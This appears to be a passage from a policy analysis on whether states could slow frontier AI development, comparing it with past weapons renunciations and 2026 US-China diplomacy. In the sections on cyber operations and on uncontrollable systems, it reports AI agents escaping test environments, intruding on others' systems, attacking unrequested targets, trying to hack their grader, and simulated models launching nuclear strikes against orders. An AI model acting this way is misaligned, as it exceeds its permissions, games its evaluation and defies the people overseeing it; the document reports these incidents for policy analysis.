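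She therefore modeled the decision to sign and later behavior together, allowing for unmeasured influences on both, such as a government's commitment to open markets. By her estimate, selection accounted for between 31% and 95% of the apparent effect of signing. Signing still made restrictions 13 percentage points less likely in a country's first year without them, but the effect almost disappeared after that.

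Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, answered that a treaty can both attract governments that mean to comply and make it harder for them to back out later. Some governments may also lift restrictions early because they plan to sign, so part of the change before signing may be an effect of the treaty.

They also showed that correcting for selection made little difference in von Stein's own model. Removing the correction raised the estimated effect for countries that had just imposed restrictions only from about 10 points to 14. Most of the gap between the two studies came from other choices, especially how each handled the passage of time.

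Simmons and Hopkins then matched between 42 and 47 of the signers with similar countries that had not signed. Signing reduced the chance of restrictions in the following year by about 24 points, with an uncertainty range of 4 to 43 points. Matching is also unreliable if the paired countries differ in an important way that nobody measured. In a later review, Simmons called the available remedies for selection "highly imperfect".

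The reply weakens von Stein's numbers more than her general point. These researchers had about 3,100 yearly observations of up to 133 countries and still could not agree on the size of the effect. A statistical correction is unlikely to work with a few dozen weapons decisions, so documents written before each decision are better evidence.

A promise can both reflect and change a government's incentives, and this applies to weapons too. The United States stopped nuclear tests before it had a full substitute, and the halt then led Congress to pay for the simulations that made tests less necessary. Testing was therefore worth less years after the halt than it had been in 1992, and anyone who used the later value would overstate how well the case fits the low-value thesis.

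### Gray's paradox

In *House of Cards* (1992), the strategist Colin Gray argued that arms control is "either impossible or unimportant", a phrase that the book's jacket credits to George Will. As Payne (2020) explains the argument in *On Deterrence, Defense and Arms Control*, hostile states need arms control most, but their hostility prevents them from agreeing. Once they stop being hostile, they can agree easily, but the agreement hardly matters. H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable 13-9* (2022) quotes a milder claim from Gray, that arms control "works best when least needed".

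Gray's argument still has defenders. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) maintains that America's adversaries arm themselves to pursue hostile political goals and use arms control to gain an advantage. Harold Brown, President Carter's defense secretary, also thought that political relations had driven arms control much more than the reverse.

One answer is that negotiations can themselves improve relations. Perkovich's *No Losers* gives the example of a secret letter that President Johnson sent to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, in January 1967. Johnson warned that building missile defenses and the weapons to defeat them would cost both countries colossal sums without making either much safer. The letter began a process that led to the SALT agreements and the 1972 treaty limiting missile defenses, while the superpowers were backing opposite sides in Vietnam.

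Hostile states can also share interests. Jervis, in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*, notes that even enemies in the Second World War refrained from using poison gas against each other. Rivals may also negotiate because each hopes to gain an advantage, so *The Purposes of Arms Control* warns against treating talks as a sign of friendlier relations. Jane Vaynman's book *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) describes how political change inside a country, such as a new leader or social unrest, makes an agreement between adversaries possible.

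These replies show that "impossible" is too strong, but they don't refute the milder version. Jervis himself attributes the great progress of the late 1980s mainly to changes inside the Soviet Union. Gray's defenders could also call the agreements of the 1970s unimportant, as Downs and colleagues nearly do. But if they can decide which agreements were important after seeing which succeeded, no evidence could count against the paradox. The low-value thesis has the same problem when people infer a weapon's value from a state's decision to give it up.

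Gray's argument points to another gap in the record of unilateral renunciation, which includes few cases from periods of intense rivalry as well as few valuable weapons. South Africa's disarmament, Bush's decisions on chemical and short-range nuclear weapons, and the American halt to nuclear testing all came between 1990 and 1992, as the Cold War was ending. The main exception is the American renunciation of biological weapons, but few officials wanted those weapons. A country that slowed frontier AI during a tense competition would differ from most of these cases in both the value of the technology and the intensity of the rivalry.

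### What could carry over

Some lessons from low-value cases depend little on the weapon's value. A government could review parts of AI development as Nixon's administration reviewed biological weapons, by asking what each part is for. It should expect to meet more resistance than Nixon's did, because the Joint Chiefs did not much want biological weapons and gave them up easily.

How a government announces its decision probably matters for valuable technologies too. Nixon needed a second decision because his first left out toxins, and a promise to limit some kind of AI could run into similar trouble if its scope were unclear.

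Past cases also suggest that a law and a substitute help restraint last. American presidents have repeatedly reversed one another on landmines, while the halt to nuclear testing, which began with a law and soon had a well-funded substitute, has lasted. Both could help with a valuable technology as well. How long a renunciation has lasted is much weaker evidence, because governments are seldom tempted to reclaim a weapon they had little use for.

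A state's willingness to give up a weapon of little military value does not show that it would give up something far more valuable. Weapons of middling value, such as the neutron bomb and landmines, are a closer match for the restraint that slowing AI might require, and the quick reversals in those two cases are discouraging.

The evidence that rivals did not take advantage of these renunciations is equally hard to apply to a high-value technology. No biological attack followed the American renunciation, but an enemy has little to gain when a country gives up a redundant weapon. It might gain a lot if the country gave up a technology that nothing else could replace. How far frontier AI fits that description is a separate question.

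### Ease of inspection

Military value may not be the only reason states give up some weapons and keep others. Coe and Vaynman (2020) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that arms control is rare because monitoring is difficult. Inspectors have to see enough to be sure that a state is complying, but if they see too much, they learn things that would help its enemies.

A technology is hard to inspect when its military and civilian forms look alike, because inspectors need close access to tell them apart. That access is riskier when the technology is widely used, since inspectors will also see other weapons and commercial secrets. Battleships are easy to tell from cargo ships. Nuclear fuel plants can serve power stations or bombs, but they are separate enough from the rest of a country's forces that many governments accept inspections. Frontier AI has both problems, because the same model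 can do military and civilian work, and both companies and armed forces use it for many purposes.

Long-range missiles show that ease of inspection can matter even when a weapon's military value stays high. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on ballistic missiles. Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites, so the Americans wanted inspectors on the ground, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos and looked quite different from space rockets. The superpowers then agreed on limits without on-site inspection, although the missiles were as important as ever. Easier inspection was only one of several changes, since American satellites had improved and the two arsenals had become more equal. The first limits also required very little.

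A state that acts alone does not need to inspect its rivals, but it gains more if they can see what it has done. Other governments could tell that the United States had stopped nuclear tests but could not easily check that it had stopped making biological weapons.

The United States gave up biological weapons even though inspection was difficult, so difficulty of inspection does not rule out a unilateral renunciation. That difficulty may have mattered little because the country lost little by stopping, whether or not others believed it had stopped. A government giving up a more valuable technology would need larger benefits to make up for its loss, and many of those benefits would depend on other countries believing that it had stopped.

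## How much frontier AI adds to a state's security and economy

Past renunciations are a poor guide to frontier AI if AI is worth far more to states than the weapons they gave up. *The Tragedy of Productivity*, a December 2025 working paper, makes the fullest argument that it is, comparing AI with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons on eight dimensions. Four of these bear most directly on what a state would lose by stopping frontier AI development.

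| Dimension | Chemical and biological weapons | Nuclear weapons | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic value | Limited, military only | High, military only | Extreme, military and economic |
| Substitutes | Conventional weapons | Conventional weapons | None |
| Separating civilian from military work | Possible in part | Possible, by checking how far a country enriches uranium | Impossible |
| Effect on reputation | Taboo | Stigma | Prestige |

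AI gets the highest rating for value because the same models can help an army and a business. The paper lists autonomous weapons, intelligence analysis, cyber operations and logistics among the military uses, and automation and higher productivity among the economic ones. It argues that the two motives reinforce each other, since companies would continue for profit if armies agreed to stop, and governments would continue for security if companies agreed to stop. It also argues that AI has no substitute, so anyone who holds back falls irreversibly behind.

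These ratings are one author's judgments. They also count economic value more than once, since it raises the rating for strategic value and is part of a separate dimension for the convergence of military and economic motives. AI's unfavorable result on all eight dimensions is therefore less striking than it sounds.

The paper is also mainly about systems that approach or exceed human-level intelligence, so it compares the expected value of a future technology with the known record of old weapons. Forecasts of this kind of value can be badly wrong, as they were at The Hague in 1899.

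A country that slowed frontier AI could still use its existing models, ordinary software and skilled people as substitutes for the newer models it would otherwise have built. It would lose the newer models' advantage over those substitutes, which might be small after three months and enormous after five years.

The word "irreversibly" also does not fit well with the rest of the paper, which argues that even a decisive lead may be temporary because rivals can copy, steal or rediscover AI capabilities. The paper cites the Chinese company DeepSeek, which came close to the best American models in early 2025 with far fewer resources. If copying is that easy, a country that fell behind could catch up, and the military advantage of moving fast would be short-lived.

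The paper tests its argument mainly against the war in Ukraine, where both sides went from dozens of drones to thousands a month within two years. This is good evidence that countries at war do not hold back from using a useful weapon. But, as the paper acknowledges, people steered most of those drones by remote control, so the numbers are weak evidence about the value of AI.

### Military use, cyber operations and codebreaking

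The best public evidence of AI's military value concerns narrow systems, which do one job and need far less computing power than a frontier model. Emelia Probasco, a researcher at Georgetown University, reported in 2024 that an American army corps using the Maven targeting software could do with about 20 people what took a unit of some 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies reported in 2025 that drones that guide themselves at the end of their flight hit their targets 70 to 80 percent of the time, compared with 10 to 20 percent for human-controlled drones. These are large effects, but a country could keep both kinds of system while slowing frontier AI.

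Much less is public about what frontier models add. In July 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with the AI companies Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Together they were worth at most about a thousandth of its annual budget, which suggests that the Pentagon was still finding out what the models could do. Intelligence agencies publish almost nothing about how much AI helps their analysts.

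The evidence on cyber operations is more recent, and some of it comes from accidents. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organizations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta have also disclosed incidents. In one of OpenAI's, which involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, a large group of agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system grading them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), notes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal.

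These incidents show that current models can break into real systems with little human help, and that the companies cannot fully control them. That lack of control makes the models less useful as weapons, just as the wind made poison gas less useful. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. No measured attack by AI has come close to this.

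A state that slowed its AI development would also have weaker tools for finding and repairing flaws in its own networks. Nixon could give up biological weapons and keep vaccine research, but the ability to find software flaws is useful for both attack and defense.

Codebreaking could be extremely valuable to a state because reading a rival's secret messages helps with almost everything else. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a method, found by one of its models, for attacking some of the mathematical problems behind new encryption designed to resist quantum computers. The method needs a quantum computer to run. A panel of cryptographers concluded in the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the method does not break the American standards, but the panel expects the attack to improve.

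Unpublished discoveries about encryption already in use have also led American officials to urge a faster switch to newer methods. The White House and the leading companies say that the companies' recent discoveries present no "immediate and widespread threat", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. A way to break a code is valuable only while rivals still use that code, so by telling everyone to switch, officials chose better protection over some of the intelligence they might have gained.

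### Research and investment

AI's contribution to its own development may matter more to a state than any single military use. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei writes that AI models have begun to write most of the code at major AI companies. But writing code is only part of research, so the share of code written by AI does not measure how much faster these companies make discoveries.

A better measure is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that models can complete. A Fudan University summary of an Anthropic report gives this length as about four minutes in March 2024 and around 12 hours for later models. METR, an organization that tests AI models, found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that public models had reached up to 27 hours. METR estimates that the length doubles about every 3.6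 months, or grows about tenfold a year.

Anthropic reported that its model Mythos Preview rewrote code to run 52 times as fast. Research as a whole speeds up by less than that, because researchers also have to choose experiments and wait for their results.

Amodei says that AI has advanced much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it increasingly helps to build its successors. If this continues, a country's lead could grow by itself, since the best model would also be the best tool for building the next one. No weapon in the historical record worked like that. This is the best argument for the rating of "extreme", but it depends on a forecast that the process will not run short of computing power, data or useful ideas.

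*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's leaked prospectus for a public share sale set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion in private funding at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. These valuations are what investors might pay for profits that the companies have mostly not yet made.

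Karpf (2026) writes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic has described a potential market of $30 trillion. That is about a quarter of the world's annual output. A potential market includes all the spending a product might someday compete for, so it is even further from actual income than a valuation is. Up to that point, Anthropic had recorded two consecutive profitable quarters.

### Evidence of smaller effects

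*The Tragedy of Productivity* reports economist Daron Acemoglu's low estimate of AI's economic effect as about 0.55% growth a year for ten years, and replies that firms cannot give up even a small advantage while their competitors are taking it. But Acemoglu's figure was the total for the decade, so his estimate is only about a tenth of the one the paper answers. A gain of roughly 0.05% a year might still matter to competing firms, but it would be far from extreme for a state.

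In his estimate, first published in 2024, Acemoglu assumed that companies could profitably automate only about 5% of the economy's tasks within ten years. That now looks too low because AI has improved so much since then. Still, companies need time to reorganize their work around better models before a country's output rises, so a state might lose little income in the first year or two of a slowdown.

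Reliability is another limit. METR's figures describe tasks that a model completes half the time. An army or a company can still use a model that fails that often if skilled people check its work, but checking takes some of the time the model saves. A commander would need a much higher success rate before letting a model act alone.

The measured value of frontier AI to a state in late 2026 is therefore large for software and some kinds of research, and uncertain for war and the wider economy. Its expected value is much larger, and governments act on what they expect a technology to be worth.

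### Why income changes the decision

Giving up a weapon usually saves money. The American biological program, for example, cost money and earned none. (Manufacturers of weapons such as landmines made profits, but mostly from government budgets.) Slowing AI would reduce income, so the effect on a country's finances, normally a small reason to renounce, becomes a reason to continue. A state acting alone comes out ahead only if:

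benefits of slowing > security lost + income lost

Suppose, with invented numbers, that slowing AI would bring a state 60 units of benefit, mostly from a lower risk of disaster, but reduce its security by 40 units. The state should slow down if those were the only effects, but not if it would also lose 35 units of income.

When two hostile countries both get better AI for their armed forces, much of the advantage cancels out, but both become richer when they get better AI for medicine or manufacturing. Income is therefore the part of AI's value most likely to last after rivals catch up, and it would remain a reason to continue developing AI even if every rival agreed to stop the military work.

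Unlike Nixon in 1969, a government that slowed AI would also face strong opposition from the companies, employees and shareholders who earn income from it, and it would collect less tax from them. Some of these people are politically powerful. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with President Trump, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

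Most Americans might accept some loss of income to slow AI development. In a September 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll reported in the same article, 55% said a slowdown would be good, and 73% worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. Lost jobs and higher electricity bills near data centers also reduce the net economic gain from AI. But voters who mildly favor a slowdown may have less influence than companies that could lose most of their value.

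Governments sometimes restrict profitable technologies unilaterally. In 1978 the United States banned most aerosol sprays containing chlorofluorocarbons, chemicals that damage the ozone layer, nine years before the main international treaty. Manufacturers could switch to other propellants fairly cheaply. The government still allowed the same chemicals in refrigerators, where they were harder to replace. This pattern resembles the low-value thesis, with economic value in place of military value.

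### The call for a slowdown in September 2026

In January 2026 Amodei published an essay arguing, in Quartz's summary, that the AI prize is too attractive to trust anyone in the race to slow it. On 12 September he called for slower development himself. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quickly agreed, as did Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns xAI. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) also lists Google leaders among the supporters of a coordinated slowdown.

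Amodei's plan had three steps, and Anthropic promised to take only the first on its own. It would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, so they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Altman said OpenAI would do the same. The second step, which included limits on the rate of progress, needed coordination among companies in democratic countries and some help from their governments. The third needed coordination with authoritarian governments. Amodei added that pacing did not mean halting model training.

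The offer to slow down was therefore mostly conditional, for reasons that reflect AI's value. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) points out that the leading companies could slow work on their models at any time, but that competition, planned share sales and the White House's wish to stay ahead of China all discourage them from doing so.

Critics saw a commercial motive in Amodei's plan for a joint slowdown. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya argued that it would concentrate power in Anthropic, and Karpf noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. A general slowdown tends to protect the leader, just as a general ban on nuclear tests protects the country with the most test data. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice commercial advantage or America's lead. His support for a joint slowdown is therefore weak evidence that he values speed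 less than his rivals do, and the fact that he did not offer to slow down alone is better evidence of how much he values speed.

He also argued that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up relatively little strategic advantage. A simple calculation gives a rough test of this for a country that slows alone. Suppose it leads by some number of months, and its rival keeps moving at the speed both had before:

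months until the rival catches up = lead in months ÷ (1 − the leader's new speed as a share of the rival's)

If the leader were eight months ahead, an invented figure, it would stay ahead for 32 months at three-quarters speed, 16 months at half speed, and eight months if it stopped completely. Amodei's claim is therefore plausible for a mild slowdown that lasts a year. The lead would last longer if the rival depended on copying the leader's work, and end sooner if AI soon did most of the research, because the rival's progress would speed up as its models improved.

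Amodei compared his plan to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles while preserving each side's deterrent. A country that can already destroy its enemy's cities gains little from another thousand missiles, so each superpower gave up relatively little by accepting a cap. The comparison only partly works, because nobody knows of a similar point at which better AI stops being useful.

President Trump rejected an AI slowdown within days of CEOs calling for one. He said that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*) and that he did not want to give up the country's edge over China (ABC News, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). If the winner takes everything, a state that slows alone gives up enormous value. A leader's public remarks are weak evidence of what he believes, but Trump also backed building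 data centers rapidly shortly before midterm elections, although many communities opposed them. This was politically risky, which suggests that he valued either AI itself or the support of the companies building it.

The argument about China is weaker if a state can protect its lead by means other than speed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that the United States has other ways to slow China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. For example, Anthropic wants the government to block sales of the most advanced chips to China. Such controls would partly substitute for speed, because they preserve the US lead by slowing China. They would do less to make up for the income American companies would lose from slower progress.

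### What companies and states have given up

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the term Trump now prefers for AI. The companies agreed to monitor their models with internal controls, to have an internal team and an outside auditor check those controls, and to have an independent board committee oversee the work. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding, and the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them, according to Robles (2026), *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

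The accord at first had no deadlines, but in early December the companies agreed to form the internal teams, hire the auditors and announce plans for technical controls by 31 December 2026. They are to have minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027 and will aim to hold the first board reviews by the same date. Stan (2026) writes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the promises remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

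Anthropic went a little further in November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei called stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. But he reported that outside evaluators had started work. He also announced that for 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research aimed at making future models more capable.

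| Promise | Conditional on others? | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI slows development of its Astra model over cybersecurity concerns (August) | No | Some time; the public was using a later version by November |
| Anthropic and OpenAI admit outside evaluators | No | Some secrecy and staff time |
| OpenAI delays its public share sale until it can make "confident safety decisions" | No | Money from public investors for now, while it seeks private funding |
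| Six companies adopt the controls in the White House accord | No stated condition, but they promised together | The cost of checks; no limit on capabilities |
| Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new frontier model for capabilities research | No; Anthropic calls it an experiment | Up to two weeks of one use of each such model |
| Companies limit the rate of progress | Yes, on other companies and governments | Nothing so far |
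| The United States and China coordinate on AI safety | Yes, on each other | Nothing so far |

Neither the United States nor China has accepted a limit on how fast it develops AI. The two have taken steps toward a hotline for reporting AI incidents, but this would not slow development. Companies' unconditional promises are mostly ones that require them to give up little, as would be expected if the low-value thesis applied to companies as well as states.

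*The Tragedy of Productivity* predicted in December 2025 that voluntary pauses would never happen or would quickly collapse. It said a verifiable pause of at least 12 months by major developers would count against its theory. Nobody has begun one, so the prediction has held for a year. This supports the theory only modestly, because a theory less pessimistic about cooperation would also have predicted no long pause so soon.

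Anthropic's 14-day wait is the only restriction in the table that directly limits the use of AI to build better AI. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström considers the wait far too short. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of Claude remain before a critical point, in which case the waits would add up to 84 days. The actual delay would probably be shorter, since Anthropic could keep using its older models for the same research during each wait.

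## Parts of AI development a state could give up cheaply

A technology can be enormously valuable as a whole even when a little more of it adds almost nothing. No large army would give up all its artillery, but losing ten guns would barely weaken an army that has 2,000. Frontier AI as a whole may be worth more to a state than any weapon that states have renounced. The low-value thesis concerns marginal value, however, so it is still consistent with a state giving up a few months of progress or a particular use of AI.

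The main reply to the argument that AI is too valuable for restraint is that a state could give up some parts of AI development with little loss. The weakness of this reply is that many small losses can add up to a large one. Suppose a country leads its rival by eight months, and it loses 2 units of value for each month it stops work while ahead and 20 for each month after it has fallen behind. It would lose 6 units by stopping for three months, but 96 by stopping for a year. If restraint brings 3 units of benefit a month, only the three-month stop is worthwhile.

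### Redundancy and the American lead

A country well ahead in AI already has better models than anyone it might fight, so the next model may add little to its security. If it also has nuclear weapons, the next model could add even less. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that even artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of work, would not let a state reliably destroy a well-prepared enemy's nuclear weapons or block every missile fired in reply. Nobody could test such an attack realistically, and the defender could use decoys or disconnect its systems from outside networks. A nuclear-armed state could therefore fall behind in AI without becoming easy to invade.

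This argument is persuasive about invasion, but states want AI for many other purposes. A nuclear threat does little to stop hacking or spying, and it earns no income. Fearon himself worries more about small groups using AI to make biological or chemical weapons, and a nuclear arsenal would do little to deter such groups.

How much a delay would harm the United States depends on its lead over China. CAISI, the American government's center for testing AI models, put the lead at about eight months in May 2026. The research group Epoch AI finds that it has averaged seven months since 2023. But Stanford University's AI Index concluded that the gap had "effectively closed", according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* (2026).

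| Source | Estimated American lead | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | About 8 months | How far the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 trails leading American models on nine tests, in fields such as hacking, software and mathematics |
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 | How long Chinese models take to match American ones on an index that combines many tests |
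| Stanford, as reported by Business Today, March 2026 | 2.7% | The difference in performance between the best model from each country |

These estimates conflict less than they seem to, because a small difference in scores can take months to close. DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, scored about 5% lower on Epoch AI's index than an OpenAI model released ten days later. According to Epoch AI's list of leading models, a Google model had reached almost exactly the same score as DeepSeek in March, so by that comparison DeepSeek was eight months behind.

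Estimates of how far Chinese models trail American ones also depend on how analysts match the models. The blogger scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that exact matches are rare because companies release models only every few weeks or months. Comparing a Chinese model with a slightly better or slightly worse American one makes the gap look too short or too long. Fitting smooth curves to both countries' results avoids some of this error.

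None of these figures measures how well either country's armed forces use AI, or how many copies of a model each country can run. The American lead in computing power is much larger. Chris McGuire, who led American policy on AI and China in the Biden White House, expected China to produce only about 2% as much AI computing power as American firms in 2026 (*How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*).

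Even a lead as short as eight months represents a lot of progress. If the length of the tasks that AI can complete doubles every 3.6 months, as METR estimates, a model eight months ahead can handle tasks nearly five times as long. A month of delay may also put a developer further behind than it used to. The best models gained about 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index after September 2024. Epoch AI found that in 2026, models that anyone can download trailed the best closed models by an average of four months and eight points, which implies a pace closer to 24 points a year. The two figures come from different comparisons, so they are only a rough sign that progress has sped up.

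Each model may also help developers build the next. Skipping one would then delay later models too, so its marginal value would include part of theirs.

McGuire thinks that much tighter controls on chip exports could stretch the American lead to 18 or 24 months. A three-month pause would then use up at most a sixth of the lead, instead of more than a third. He wants the longer lead to push China into serious negotiations, not to let the United States slow down. Redundancy is therefore a reasonable argument for a short delay by the leading country, especially if its lead is growing. It gives China much less reason to slow down, because a country that is behind still lacks what the next model would bring.

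### Systems that their owners cannot control

A weapon that cannot be controlled may have little value to its owner or even do more harm than good, which was one of the objections to biological weapons in 1969. Several AI companies disclosed in 2026 that their systems had broken out of test environments. If more capable systems are harder to control, a state might give them up purely to protect itself.

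*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) concludes that current methods of control cannot guarantee that frontier models will behave reliably in military use. It describes an experiment in which five language models played national leaders in simulated crises. All five tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. In later simulations with 12 newer models, some launched nuclear strikes against their supervisors' orders, and better reasoning did not solve the problem.

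These were role-playing exercises with general-purpose models, some of them now old, and an army would presumably train and test a system before relying on it. The results are therefore weak evidence about how often a military system would fail, but a good reason not to let a general-purpose model act alone.

Officials can agree on how an AI system would benefit their country and still disagree about whether it is worth having. Suppose a system produces 50 units of benefit if it stays under control and 400 units of harm if it does not.

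| Believed chance of losing control | Expected value to the owner |
|---|---|
| 2% | 49 − 8 = 41 units |
| 11% | About zero |
| 20% | 40 − 80 = −40 units |

Officials will want to build the system if they believe the 2% figure and stop it if they believe the 20% figure. Nobody can measure this chance well, so governments act on what they believe. They may also distrust anyone who warns them. Asia Times (2026) reported that in July 2026 Chinese state media and commentators attributed the American wish for talks about AI risks to a fear of losing the race. McGuire similarly thinks that Beijing worries more about falling further behind than about dangerous models. If each government treats the other's warnings as a tactic, evidence of danger will do less to lower the value they see in AI.

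AI also differs from biological weapons in ways that weaken this argument. Engineers may be able to make AI easier to control, whereas nobody could make the wind that carries biological agents predictable, so a state has a reason to continue AI research. A state that renounces its own dangerous system also remains exposed to its rivals' systems, so stopping removes only the danger from its own system unless its restraint changes what rivals do.

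Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, argues in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that rivalry already leads companies to cut corners on safety and security. If he is right, others might feel less pressure to do so if one leader slowed down, although they could also see an opportunity to overtake it.

### Narrower substitutes

A state would lose less by giving up the most general AI systems if narrower or better-understood ones could do most of the same work. The best evidence that they could comes from specific tasks. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, transformed a field of biology even though it cannot hold a conversation. Self-guiding drones don't need a frontier model either.

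But a program's excellence at one task does not show that a collection of such programs would replace a general model. Much of what customers pay for is a general model's ability to switch between tasks, including ones nobody planned for. To replace it, developers would have to build and maintain a separate substitute for each important use.

There is even less evidence that systems with provable safety guarantees could replace current models. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) describes a proposal by the physicist Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro to extract an understandable algorithm from a trained model and rewrite it as code with a mathematical proof that it meets a safety requirement. Such a proof might rule out certain harmful outputs. However, this is a research plan, and nobody has shown that the resulting system would be as useful as the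 original model.

The American halt to nuclear testing suggests that a state can sometimes give something up before a substitute is finished. A government could likewise limit some frontier AI work while funding narrower tools. This would be riskier than the testing halt because the weapons laboratories could rely on data from past tests, while developers of narrow AI would have to match a general technology that may still be improving elsewhere.

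### Advances that spread to rivals

A leading country may pay for an advance that soon helps its rivals almost as much. McGuire describes Chinese companies obtaining American technology by smuggling chips and by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Open release spreads advances even faster because anyone can download the model. Once rivals have matched an advance, everyone has the more dangerous technology.

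Rebecca Gibbons, who studies nuclear policy, quotes two experts who find "no comparable analog" in the nuclear world to releasing a powerful and improvable capability to the public (Gibbons 2026, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*). A government could get the full value of its warheads while keeping them away from everyone else, but an AI company has to give customers access to its model to earn money from it, which gives competitors outputs to copy.

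A leading state that stops development prevents an advance from spreading but also loses the advance itself. It could instead keep the advance and protect it by securing its computers, watching for customers who copy its models' outputs, and not releasing its best models openly. Open release is therefore a better candidate than development for something a state could give up with little loss. But an American promise not to release open models would achieve less than it once might have, because Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot also release strong ones.

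The argument for slowing development is strongest where rivals depend on copying. If Chinese laboratories would have made the same discovery a few months later anyway, the United States would give up its advantage by slowing down and would delay the spread only slightly. Nobody knows how much of China's progress comes from copying, so the United States can't easily tell whether its next model would help China enough to be a bad investment.

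### Human control of nuclear weapons

The United States and China have already agreed on one narrow restraint. At a meeting in Peru on 16 November 2024, President Biden and President Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (White House, *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping*, 2024). Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told reporters it was the first time the two countries had made such a statement (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024).

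The United States gave up almost nothing by agreeing with China to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. Three weeks earlier, Biden had repeated that a human should always remain "in the loop" for nuclear decisions (Liang, 2024, *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security*). The United States had already adopted this policy without waiting for China. Sullivan said that neither country had been about to hand control of its nuclear weapons to AI, according to The Edge Singapore.

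The United States and China don't need a machine's speed to retaliate against a nuclear attack, because both have missile submarines that could survive it and respond later. An automatic launch system could still have some military value, since it could retaliate even if an enemy killed the country's leaders. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter for this purpose in the 1980s, but according to most accounts, officers in a bunker still had to approve the launch. A false alarm could cause an automatic system to start a war that destroys both countries.

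The 2024 statement also did not rule out the more valuable uses of AI, including detecting attacks, choosing targets and advising a president. Fujimoto and Benz describe Pentagon plans for a joint command network that would rely on AI to analyze information and would be linked to nuclear command and communications. The ban on blinding lasers similarly let armies keep the lasers they found most useful.

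Even so, it took a year of difficult diplomacy, according to Jacob Stokes and Daniel Remler's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (CNAS, 2026). They write that China raised cooperation on AI at a summit in October 2025, but no further discussions had followed by May 2026. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold regular talks and open a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House did not explain what would count as an incident, according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026).

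In Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Trump and Xi extended the idea of human control from nuclear weapons to conventional war, at least by the American account. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

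McGuire had predicted the opposite earlier in 2026, calling nuclear decisions "likely a class of one" because he saw no other military capability in which both governments would willingly give up the advantages of AI. The Shenzhen agreement is weak evidence against his prediction. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the agreement will work. If "major" excludes most drone strikes and an officer who approves a long list of targets counts as human involvement, neither army has given up much.

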